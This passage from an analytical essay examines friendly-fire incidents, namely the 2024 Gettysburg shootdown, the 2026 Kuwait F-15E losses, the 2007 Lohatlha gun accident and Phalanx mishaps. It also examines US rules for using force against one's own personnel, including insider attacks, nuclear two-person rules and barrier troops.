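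The ship's IFF had been unreliable for weeks. Sailors told investigators about out-of-date returns on the display, Mode 5 replies that never appeared, and replies that did not match the radar picture shared between ships and aircraft. The Washington Times reports that the new watch taking over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew direct combat, did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command.

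A sailor who does not know about the fault will read too much into a contact's silence. Suppose the sailor thinks an unknown contact is equally likely to be a missile or a returning jet, and that 19 in 20 friendly jets answer a query. If the equipment works, silence raises the chance of a missile from 50 to about 95 per cent. If it is broken, every contact is silent and the chance stays at 50 per cent, but a sailor who thinks it is working will still put the chance at about 95 per cent.

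A fault on the ship also affects more aircraft than a fault in one transponder. When the Tornado's IFF failed in 2003, only the Tornado lost its protection. If the cruiser's system was faulty, any returning jet could appear as unknown, and several unknowns flying towards the carrier in succession could look like a salvo of missiles.

The data network, Link 16, should have provided a second check, since friendly aircraft use it to broadcast their identity and position. It had gone down for about three hours that evening, after weeks of performance that investigators called "noticeably degraded." Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the cruiser also had defects in the equipment that handles these position reports.

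*Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return, according to investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The air wing's briefing on air defence did not reach every unit. When the early Houthi response led commanders to switch strike jets to defending the ships, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to object. When the last jets came back, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

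The belief that no friendly aircraft were still flying may have contributed more to the shootdown than the IFF fault. A crew that believed this would conclude that an unknown contact heading for the carrier had to be hostile, even if they distrusted their IFF.

The crew had little time to correct the error by watching the tracks develop. They had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. The radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft overhead, was malfunctioning.

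### The finding against the captain

The Navy's investigators concluded that Hodges' decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given "the totality of information available" to him. (TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", but four other outlets print "reasonable".) The investigators also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

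These findings are hard to reconcile if the only question is what Hodges should have done with what he knew when he fired. If he believed that the IFF worked and that all friendly aircraft had landed, firing at a contact closing on the carrier was a natural choice. The investigators concluded that he could have understood that the equipment was faulty and the watch poorly trained, and acted to address both problems. On that view, his more serious mistakes came before the engagement. A rule requiring his consent would not have corrected them, because he did consent.

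The investigators also blamed watch crews across the strike group, who they wrote "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The crews did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when somebody else is making a mistake. Such backup is a strong argument for involving several people in a decision to fire, since one of them may see what the others have missed. The strike group's lawyer did see what others had missed, but had no quick way to stop the cruiser.

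Crews learn to challenge each other by working together, and these crews had done little of that. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of tankers to refuel the ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. A strike group official quoted by Air Force Times complained that the crews had rushed from one exercise to the next, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else. Hodges controlled none of this. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and inexperience.

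A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", and officials said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting defects in Aegis. On every affected ship, the person deciding whether to fire might therefore have been looking at a misleading display. But the fault cannot fully explain the shootdown. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and only *Gettysburg* that night had the combination of an uninformed watch, a missed planning session and a belief that the sky was empty.

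The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that a senior official admitted lacking "full confidence" that the service had dealt with everything that could go wrong.

Hodges left his post in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause. The Navy says it took "accountability actions" but will not publish them. Some of the aircrew were so angry about the apparent lack of accountability that their accounts ended up on social media. One argument for keeping a person in charge of firing is that somebody can answer for the result, but this argument is weaker when the public cannot find out whether anybody did.

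### Patriot and Aegis compared

A month before the shootdown, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which compares how the Army and the Navy use their air defence systems. The paper argues that an organisation's training and rules can strengthen or weaken automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

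Aegis and Patriot are useful to compare because they have similar capabilities. Aegis's Auto SM and Auto-Special settings correspond to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

The Army and Navy trained their crews to use Patriot and Aegis differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described the training as "rote drills". On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and they can do this manually even when the computer is set to identify tracks automatically. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army was biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

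They do not claim that the Navy's approach is safe. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. By their account, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. The Army's approach did not always remove the human decision either. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot. Hawley says the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode, so Kahn and colleagues are probably referring to the Tornado.

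The *Gettysburg* case supports part of Kahn and colleagues' comparison of Aegis and Patriot. The Navy treated the launches as a captain's decision, made with a team around him, which is how Kahn and colleagues say Aegis ships work. But Breaking Defense reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Kahn and colleagues associate that failing with Patriot and describe the Navy as having the opposite tendency. The crew of *Gettysburg* trusted a faulty display and needed to know which piece of equipment to doubt that night. Teaching sailors to be sceptical in general would not have fixed both this error and that of the *Vincennes* crew, who misread a correct display.

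Kahn and colleagues cite a 1991 Navy training manual as evidence, but it can also be read less favourably to the Navy. The manual warns sailors that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and tells them to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that does not answer. But it adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a sailor who followed this advice would fire despite distrusting the IFF.

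The record does not show which service's approach causes fewer mistakes. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. If the Navy correctly engaged one target in each attempt, *Gettysburg*'s two mistaken shots would be about 1 per cent of its engagements, against 18 per cent for American Patriot units in 2003. But both figures count two errors, so the gap reflects how many real targets each service faced, not how well its crews recognised friendly aircraft.

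### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington), the third day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

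Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es, citing three people familiar with initial reports. One US official said that its pilot had launched three missiles, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Another said that this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. The F/A-18 account and the earlier reference to "air defenses" can both be true, since a country's air defenses include fighters, although many readers took the term to mean missile batteries on the ground.

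Some physical evidence suggests that a fighter, rather than a ground battery, shot down the F-15Es. TWZ's 2026 article on the Kuwaiti F/A-18 reports that one F-15E fell with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, and that everybody survived. Both facts suggest that the jets were hit from behind by small missiles rather than by the larger ones that ground batteries usually fire. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the crews may have had no warning. TWZ treats this as an inference and does not rule out a ground battery.

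In June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait below 50 feet to bomb an American base, and that the resulting confusion had led a Kuwaiti jet to attack the F-15Es. They had an obvious interest in taking credit, but CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. A Kuwaiti pilot who had heard that enemy fighters were in the area would have had more reason to suspect a fighter than one looking only for drones.

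In June, Binnie (2026) still called the single-pilot account "uncorroborated" in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. This listing supports the original announcement but does not establish who fired or why. No final investigation report was public by early December 2026.

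By 5 March, a New Lines Magazine commentary had drawn a lesson about AI from the shootdowns, connecting them with that year's dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. It mentioned the Wall Street Journal's account but said that the "general consensus" pointed to a Patriot missile. It also conceded that the public might never learn whether software, people or both were at fault. The cause was too uncertain for the case to be good evidence about AI. Later reporting makes human error look more likely, though a faulty instrument or a wrong instruction could still have misled the pilot.

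New Lines Magazine asked whether all three jets had failed to answer an IFF query or whether the fault was at the receiving end. Suppose again that one friendly transponder in twenty fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that three particular aircraft all fail to reply is one in 8,000. A cause common to all three is much more likely. The shooter's equipment may have been faulty, as on *Gettysburg*, the two air forces may not have shared the right codes, or the shooter may never have sent a query.

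If the single-pilot account is right, Kuwait is a stronger counterexample than *Gettysburg* to the claim that a human decision prevents fratricide. Hodges relied on a large automated system and a team of people to identify what was in the air. A fighter pilot has instruments too, but he can also look out of the cockpit, and this one would have been flying in daylight. He apparently had three separate chances to decide whether to fire, and did not reconsider after the first two shots. He may have treated the later shots as following from his initial judgment that the group was hostile, in which case requiring a new decision for each missile added little protection.

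Another case followed on 4 December 2026, when a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. The pilot was recovered in good condition. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet. Two days after the crash, CENTCOM was still investigating, and it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16.

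## Automatic guns that hit their own side: South Africa in 2007 and naval close-in weapons

In the missile shootdowns of 2003 and 2024, a crew or a computer mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun on a South African army range killed nine soldiers without anyone having mistaken them for a target. The gun was in manual mode, and the army's inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part, although the press described a robot running wild. Naval guns that can find and shoot at targets by themselves also hit friendly ships or aircraft in 1989, 1991 and 1996.

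### How an automatic gun engages a target

The US-made Phalanx is a warship's last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. It combines a 20 mm gun, a radar and a computer on a single mount. In automatic mode it works in a loop:

1. The radar searches the sky around the ship and measures the range, speed and direction of each object it finds.
2. The computer picks out objects that are closing fast on a course that would hit the ship or pass near it.
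3. The radar tracks the chosen target and the computer aims ahead of it. A shell takes about a second to cover a kilometre, and in that second a missile flying just below the speed of sound moves about 300 metres.
4. The gun fires, and the radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the target. The computer measures how far the shells are missing by and shifts the aim to close the gap.
5. Firing continues until the computer judges that the target is destroyed or no longer a threat. The radar then goes back to searching, and if the same object still meets the criteria, the gun engages it again.

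According to The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996), a crew can set Phalanx to fire two seconds after it detects a target, at nearly 3,000 rounds a minute. At that setting, a sailor who sees the gun turn the wrong way has about two seconds to stop it.

The computer selects a target by how it moves, which does not show whose it is. Deciding when to stop firing is also difficult. A damaged missile may still have enough momentum to reach the ship, so a gun that stops at the first hit may stop too early. But a gun that keeps firing until nothing is left will follow the wreckage down towards the sea, where there may be other ships. Shells that miss continue past the target, and nothing in the control loop measures what is behind it.

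### What happened at Lohatlha

The South African gun was an Oerlikon GDF Mark V, a towed weapon with two 35 mm barrels. According to a Wired article quoted in Isegoria's *Robot Cannon Kills 9, Wounds 14* (2007), it can use radar and laser range finders to lock on to aircraft. But the crew had set it to "manual" and were practising against ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away.

The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament four days later. According to his statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the army had placed eight guns in a line, 20 metres apart, for instruction. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. In manual mode, a crew sights the gun on its target and then clamps the barrel. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others carried on, which was the normal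 drill. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and pointed down the line, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds. They hit the next gun and killed or injured soldiers at all the guns beyond it. Nine people died and 15 were hurt, when the seven other crews had only 28 members in total.

Reports differ on how long the burst lasted. Lekota's written statement gives less than a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel of this type of gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second. At that rate, one barrel would take roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds and just under one second to fire eight, and it could fire only one or two in an eighth of a second. Somebody probably mixed up the figures. Whichever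 is right, the burst ended before anyone could have reached the controls.

### The runaway robot story

The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported a much longer incident in *9 killed in army horror*. In their account, the gun jammed, some of its ammunition exploded, and it then spun through 360 degrees, firing hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. An officer tried to shut it down but could not, "because the computer gremlin had taken over". The army's spokesman told the reporters that the computerised gun had "opened fire uncontrollably", though he also said he assumed the problem was mechanical.

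The story then spread abroad. Boing Boing (2007) quoted Noah Shachtman of Wired, who wrote that such weapons occasionally "start firing mysteriously on their own". Gizmodo's headline on 18 October was "Robot Cannon Goes Berserk, Kills 9", two days after Lekota told parliament that the gun had fired a single short burst. Lemonodor (2007), a blog, compared the two versions and mocked Gizmodo for choosing the wrong one.

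The injuries support the minister's account. He told parliament that the shells had struck all the casualties from the right, and that the injured had lost right hands or right legs. One burst from the right-hand end of the line would cause such injuries in people facing forwards. A gun spinning through several full circles would probably have hit people, including its own crew, from other directions.

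In January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of the army's board of inquiry. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. The board's engineers also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. They checked the army's 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten. Engelbrecht adds that the board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence.

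There is strong evidence against a software fault, since the crew were not using computer control and the inquiry found a broken part. But the findings Lekota announced do not explain how the broken part allowed the gun to move despite the clamp. They do suggest that "manual" described only how the crew meant to aim the gun, and that something else could still move it.

Clearing everyone of negligence is harder to accept, because an inspection could have found a fault present in about one gun in five. Normal use had not revealed it. Earlier that week another battery had done the same exercise, and all eight guns had fired 500 to 800 rounds each without trouble. The army's defence is that the manufacturer had given it no guidance on maintaining the pins. The board recommended redesigning the gun, and Army Technology later called the cause a design flaw.

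Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops did not seem to have been in place. These barriers keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, and Young said they would also have cut its electrical and hydraulic power. Before the inquiry reported, he had also suspected software, according to MyBroadband's *Software kills soldiers*. He was wrong about the software, but his point about the end-stops holds whatever made the gun turn.

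An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, asked a similar question about the fixed pins that limit the gun's firing area. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* records that he was still asking for the full report under a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) shows that the dispute over publishing it began before Lekota announced the findings. Without the report, the public could not check whether the army had left out a simple safeguard.

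### Three accidents with Phalanx

On 11 October 1989, two US Navy ships, *El Paso* and *Iwo Jima*, were on a gunnery exercise in the Atlantic, about 80 miles from Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles or fragments from *El Paso*'s Phalanx killed *Iwo Jima*'s navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor. The usual explanation is that the gun hit a target drone and then engaged it again as it fell, with *Iwo Jima* behind it. This explanation is uncertain because the Navy's first statements did not mention a drone.

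If this account is right, the stopping rule failed, and the drone's fall made that failure dangerous. To hit a drone a kilometre away and 150 metres up, the gun has to point about 8 degrees above the horizontal, and shells that miss will pass far above a ship a kilometre behind the drone. As the drone falls, the gun follows it down until that ship is in the line of fire. An exercise that was safe when the gun started firing could become unsafe a few seconds later, even though neither ship had done anything unusual.

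The 1991 accident happened in combat off Kuwait. On 25 February, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile at the battleship *Missouri*. The missile crossed close behind her before the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot it down, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. *Missouri* had released chaff, reflective material that decoys a missile's radar. The frigate *Jarrett* was two to three miles away with her Phalanx in automatic mode. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports that the gun "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff". *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Most bounced off, but one went through a thin part of the ship's structure and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

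The gun selected the wrong target, and the Department of Defense does not explain why. Chaff is designed to look like a real object on radar, but it slows down almost at once and drifts with the wind, so a gun that targets fast-approaching objects should ignore it. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* notes that *Missouri*'s crew had switched her own four Phalanx guns to engage automatically, and they did not fire. That makes a fault in *Jarrett*'s gun or its settings more likely than a general tendency of Phalanx guns to fire at chaff. The mistake was also especially likely to endanger a friendly ship, because ships release chaff near themselves, so a gun firing at it will often be firing towards the ship.

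In June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it. Both crew members ejected, and *Yugiri* rescued them. Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault, but the Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996) reports that their investigation blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for not noticing.

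Target selection failed in this case too, but because of a person's timing. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind it, which would have put the target about 23 seconds behind the aircraft. An order given 20 seconds early would have let the gun fire while the aircraft was closer than the target. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, or about half a second of flight, which would have left almost no margin for error. The American figure is more plausible, because Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* also gives a long tow, of 5.5 to 6 kilometres, and live firing with such a short cable would have been reckless.

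The exercise was meant to test how fast the crew would respond, which may have encouraged the officer to give the order early. If the gun was in automatic mode, his order had much the same effect as the Patriot director's "ready" order in 2003. Phalanx has since gained infrared and optical cameras that let an operator see what the gun is pointing at, but these help only if the gun's settings give the operator time to look before it fires.

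### Firing cut-outs and safe sectors

Warships have long used firing cut-outs to stop their guns from hitting their own masts and decks. A cut-out breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at part of the ship. The gun can still swing across the blocked area and fire again once it reaches the other side. Older cut-outs use mechanical switches, and newer ones use a stored map of the forbidden bearings and elevations.

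A safe sector is the range of directions in which a gun may fire during a particular exercise or from a particular position. The computer can enforce it, as it does with the boundaries an Oerlikon crew sets in advance for "electric" mode, or end-stops can physically block the gun from turning past it.

These limits are reliable because they need so little information. A ship's mast is always in the same place relative to the gun, so the equipment only has to measure where the barrel is pointing, without identifying anything. At Lohatlha the guns and their crews were also in known positions, and an end-stop a few degrees to the left of the targets could have protected the whole line. Software limits might have failed if the broken part had let the gun turn without the computer's control.

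A no-fire sector drawn to protect another ship soon covers empty water, because the ship moves. A ship 180 metres long, moving at 15 knots, travels its own length in 23 seconds. When the firing ship turns, any limit fixed to its deck turns with it. A wider sector allows for some movement, but it also stops the gun from firing in more of the directions from which a missile might come.

Japanese officials said the gun on *Yugiri* was supposed to be programmed so that it could not hit the aircraft. Fixed limits on where the gun could fire would not have been enough alone, because the target was following the aircraft through the same part of the sky. A person or another part of the system had to keep the gun from firing until the aircraft had gone.

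A computer could instead move the forbidden area with each friendly ship or aircraft, using the positions they report. This method would depend on the kind of information that failed aboard *Gettysburg* in 2024. A person in a lifeboat or on an open deck might not be reporting a position.

Even with perfect information, a commander would have to choose between risks. A missile aimed at *Missouri* flies towards her, so a rule that stopped *Jarrett* from ever firing in *Missouri*'s direction could also stop *Jarrett* from defending her. Allowing the shot means accepting that some shells may hit the battleship. With two seconds between detection and firing, the commander has to choose before the missile appears.

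## Rules that allow deliberate force against one's own troops

Nobody meant to shoot a comrade in the Lohatlha and Phalanx incidents. But soldiers sometimes have to decide whether to fire on someone clearly on their own side who is shooting at others or seems about to. The published US rules for this situation are mostly the same ones troops use against enemies and intruders.

### What the Standing Rules of Engagement test

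The Standing Rules of Engagement govern the use of force by US troops abroad. They date from 2005 and are still partly secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy after a freedom-of-information request. As in air defence, unit commanders have a right and a duty of self-defence. Individual soldiers may also defend themselves unless their commander restricts this. In both cases the right depends on one of two things:

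- A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Force that directly stops US troops from doing their duties also counts.
- Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of the same kind.

Personnel of any rank may judge whether force is imminent, using the facts known at the time. Under the rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

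Neither definition mentions the attacker's uniform or nationality, so an American sergeant who opens fire on his own platoon commits a hostile act.

Which side a person belongs to matters in other ways. Once US authorities declare a force hostile, troops may fire at its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, describes this as a shift "from conduct to status". A US unit may also always protect other US forces nearby, but only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise it to protect allied troops or foreign civilians. On paper, a soldier's authority to use force against a comrade who aims a rifle at someone may therefore depend more on the victim's nationality than on the attacker's.

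Before firing, troops should warn the attacker and give him a chance to stop, if time and circumstances permit. They may use heavier force than he does, but no more than they need to respond decisively. They may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues, so they should stop once a soldier throws down his rifle and steps away from it.

Guards and military police work under a stricter set of rules, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force, which cover security duties at US bases everywhere. These rules allow deadly force only when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. They apply to a guard who finds a soldier shooting people in a barracks. A patrol attacked by one of its own members abroad comes under the Standing Rules of Engagement instead, though in practice both the guard and the patrol could fire immediately.

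Some military lawyers think the self-defence provisions of the Standing Rules of Engagement rest on a mistake. Corn (2016), an Army lawyer, traces them in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* to Cold War guidance for naval forces, which treated a soldier's self-defence as a small version of a nation's. He thinks this led many officers to believe that every soldier has a natural right of self-defence that no order can override. Corn argues that soldiers on operations use force as agents of the state, so the state decides when they may use it.

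His main example is Michael Behenna, an Army lieutenant who killed a detainee in Iraq. Behenna had orders to take the man home and release him, but he drove him into the desert, stripped him and interrogated him at gunpoint. Behenna testified that the man threw a piece of concrete and lunged for the pistol. A court-martial convicted him, and an appeals court held that he had lost the right to self-defence by unlawfully threatening the man with deadly force. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, objecting to the use of principles suited to a "stateside barroom brawl".

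Corn has the better argument, at least in cases between comrades. If Behenna could claim self-defence, so could a soldier who attacked his own unit and then shot the first person to resist. But under the appeals court's approach, whoever judges a confrontation has to know how it began.

### Insider attacks in Afghanistan

In the later years of the war in Afghanistan, Afghan soldiers and police repeatedly attacked the coalition troops who trained them and fought beside them. In 2012, the worst year, they killed dozens. The coalition responded by posting "guardian angels", armed soldiers who watched over their colleagues during meetings and training.

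The Afghan forces were allies, so a guardian angel could not treat them as a declared hostile force and could shoot only in response to their conduct. Under the Standing Rules, an American guard could shoot an Afghan soldier who was firing on US troops nearby or was about to. He did not need permission unless his commander had restricted self-defence. He did need higher authorisation to protect a British or German instructor in the same room. The lawyers' handbook describes such authorisation as usual in combined operations.

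A loaded rifle was poor evidence that an Afghan soldier was a threat, because carrying one was part of his job. It would be alarming if a stranger walked into a base with one, but with a soldier, a guard had to look for something more specific, such as a sudden movement of the muzzle towards people.

Suppose that one meeting in 10,000 includes an attacker, that nine attackers in ten make such a movement before firing, and that an innocent soldier makes it by accident in one meeting in 1,000. Over 100,000 meetings, the guards will see the movement about nine times from attackers and 100 times from innocent soldiers. If they fire every time, they will kill about 11 innocent soldiers for each attacker. For at least half of their shots to hit attackers, innocent soldiers could make the movement in no more than about one meeting in 11,000.

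These figures are invented, but guards faced the same problem whenever attacks were rare and weapons were common. Waiting for better evidence would have spared innocent Afghans but let some attackers fire first.

Evidence from Afghanistan suggests that soldiers often misjudged civilians' intent. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews to compare how American, British, French and German forces applied self-defence there. Gaston describes troops who shot people for digging irrigation ditches, which looked like planting bombs, or for running away during night raids. American soldiers killed a man crossing a river because he was carrying a yellow jerry can, which bomb-makers often used, but he had no weapon or bomb parts. Gaston also cites a US Defense Department study that found that mistaking civilians' actions for hostile intent was a leading cause of civilian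 casualties.

Those soldiers were judging strangers, often from a distance. A guardian angel was closer and might have known the man he was watching. But familiarity could also mislead him, since insiders have the advantage of being expected there.

Warnings help less indoors than at a roadblock. The lawyers' handbook explains that signs, loudspeakers, lasers and warning shots at a checkpoint give a driver the chance to stop, and that his reaction is evidence of what he intends. If he drives through several warnings, soldiers have better grounds for firing than when they first saw the car. This evidence is imperfect too. A US commander told Gaston of cases in which a car was speeding to get a pregnant woman to a hospital.

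An order to lower a rifle works the same way, since an innocent soldier will probably obey it. But an attacker across a table can fire in the second it takes to give the order. Any lesser measure had to come earlier, through the guard's visible presence, his position, and rules about who could bring a loaded weapon into the room.

Later review of such decisions was weak. Military and civilian lawyers told Gaston that self-defence claims were harder to investigate than other cases, because the standards were unclear and investigators deferred to what the soldier said he had perceived. Soldiers from European countries, where self-defence usually comes from domestic criminal law, were often more cautious because they feared prosecution. One French commander described a shepherd who appeared to be reporting a convoy's position by telephone. The commander would not have ordered his men to shoot,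 but he believed that many other coalition forces would have. Two guardian angels from different countries, each following his own national rules, could therefore have seen the same Afghan soldier make the same movement and reached different decisions.

### Guarding nuclear weapons from the people who work on them

Armed forces that keep nuclear weapons also have to guard against insiders. The people who maintain the weapons have clearance, a uniform and a reason to handle them, and one of these people might try to damage or steal a weapon.

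The main protection is the two-person rule. The Air Force (2020) forbids anyone to be alone in a "no-lone zone", an area where they could tamper with a nuclear weapon or one of its critical components. At least two people must be present, both certified as reliable, trained for the task and able to recognise at once if the other does something wrong. Some storage areas have two locks on the entrance, and no one person may be able to open both.

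Under this rule, anyone alone in the zone with an opportunity to tamper commits a violation, even if he does nothing and never thinks of it, so nobody has to work out what a colleague intends. Staff must report every violation. A team member may go to the lavatory out of sight of the others, provided that he cannot reach anything important from there.

Reliability checks begin before any question of force arises. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) requires continuous evaluation of people who work with nuclear weapons. The Air Force also requires them to report colleagues who seem unreliable and to disclose their own medical or other problems that might affect their work. A supervisor can remove a technician from the team on much weaker evidence than would justify shooting them.

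If a technician starts an unauthorised act, his partner must take "immediate, positive steps" to stop it. The Air Force's chapter on the two-person rule does not mention deadly force, but a Department of Defense directive, *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016, current text 2020), authorises armed guards and police to use it. They may do so, when reasonable, to prevent the actual theft or sabotage of "assets vital to national security", such as nuclear weapons. The directive makes no exception for a thief or saboteur who works at the site.

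Guards normally need a reasonable belief that a person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. For nuclear weapons, the President has already made part of that judgment by designating them as vital assets, because their theft or sabotage would create such a threat. A guard therefore does not have to estimate how many people a stolen warhead might kill, but he still has to decide whether he is watching a theft.

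A guard in the doorway may find it hard to tell whether a technician opening a panel is repairing the weapon or sabotaging it, because the difference can lie in one step of a procedure. The technician's partner is trained to notice the difference. The guard who controls entry cannot count as one of the two team members inside the zone, and he may know much less about the work. The person best able to recognize sabotage may therefore not be the one authorized to shoot, and the partner may have to alert the guard with a few shouted words.

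The guard must give a spoken warning if he can do so without unreasonably increasing the danger to others. He should use lesser force if it could reasonably be expected to work just as safely. He may not fire warning shots on land in the United States. A spoken warning probably helps more here than in an Afghan training room, since an honest technician can stop work and explain himself, but a saboteur who needs only a few more seconds will use that time to finish.

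Several people review incidents afterwards. Staff immediately report departures from the two-person rule to a supervisor, and a suspiciously broken seal leads to an investigation. After an incident involving a US nuclear weapon, a senior Pentagon official orders a review of procedures if one is needed. The test for a shooting is whether it was reasonable in "the totality of the circumstances". Investigators can therefore consider what the guard could not have known, such as whether the partner's alarm was a mistake, and can blame someone other than the guard.

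### Mutiny, flight and barrier troops

Mutiny is a crime in military law, but soldiers who commit it do not automatically become lawful targets. Under the Standing Rules, whether force may be used against them again depends on what they do. Mutineers who seize an armoury and fire on loyal troops commit a hostile act. So do mutineers who hold a driver at gunpoint to stop a convoy, because force that directly impedes US forces in their duties also counts as a hostile act. A platoon that sits down and refuses to advance does not commit one, because it has used no force.

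On a base, guards may use less than deadly force to overcome even passive resistance to a lawful arrest. A commander facing a sit-down mutiny can therefore have the mutineers dragged away, but he needs evidence of a threat to life or to specially protected property before anyone may shoot.

The rules on flight are similar. Under the 2016 directive, guards may use deadly force to arrest a fleeing person only if they have probable cause to believe that he committed an offence that inflicted or threatened serious injury or death, and that his escape would put others in imminent danger. A soldier who has killed two comrades and is running towards a crowded mess hall with a rifle meets both conditions, while a frightened recruit who climbs the fence and goes home does not meet either.

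The 2005 rules for guards were looser. They allowed deadly force when it was necessary to arrest someone who had probably committed a serious offence, without separately requiring that his escape would endanger anyone.

Barrier troops are units that an army places behind its own front line with orders to stop soldiers from retreating, by shooting them if necessary. The Soviet army used them in the Second World War. The senior commander makes the important decision when he posts the unit and gives the order. The soldiers at the barrier then have to judge whether the people coming towards them have permission to leave the front.

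Barrier troops have little evidence of who is deserting. A deserter, a messenger, a lost man and a soldier retreating on orders from an officer who has since been killed may all be walking in the same direction. The barrier troops can arrest them or order them to stop, and an army that needs every soldier has reason to prefer sending them back. But if hundreds of men run at once, nobody has time to question them. A court may later find few witnesses, and the senior officers who would open an inquiry are often the ones who gave the order to use force.

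An army might still argue that shooting a few fleeing soldiers could save many others, if their unit's flight would let the enemy surround three more units. Research on barrier troops supports only part of this argument. It finds that they stop some soldiers from fleeing, but also raise casualties and reduce initiative. The loss of initiative may be the most damaging effect, because a unit that cannot fall back without permission may stay in a hopeless position even when its officers can see a better one behind them.

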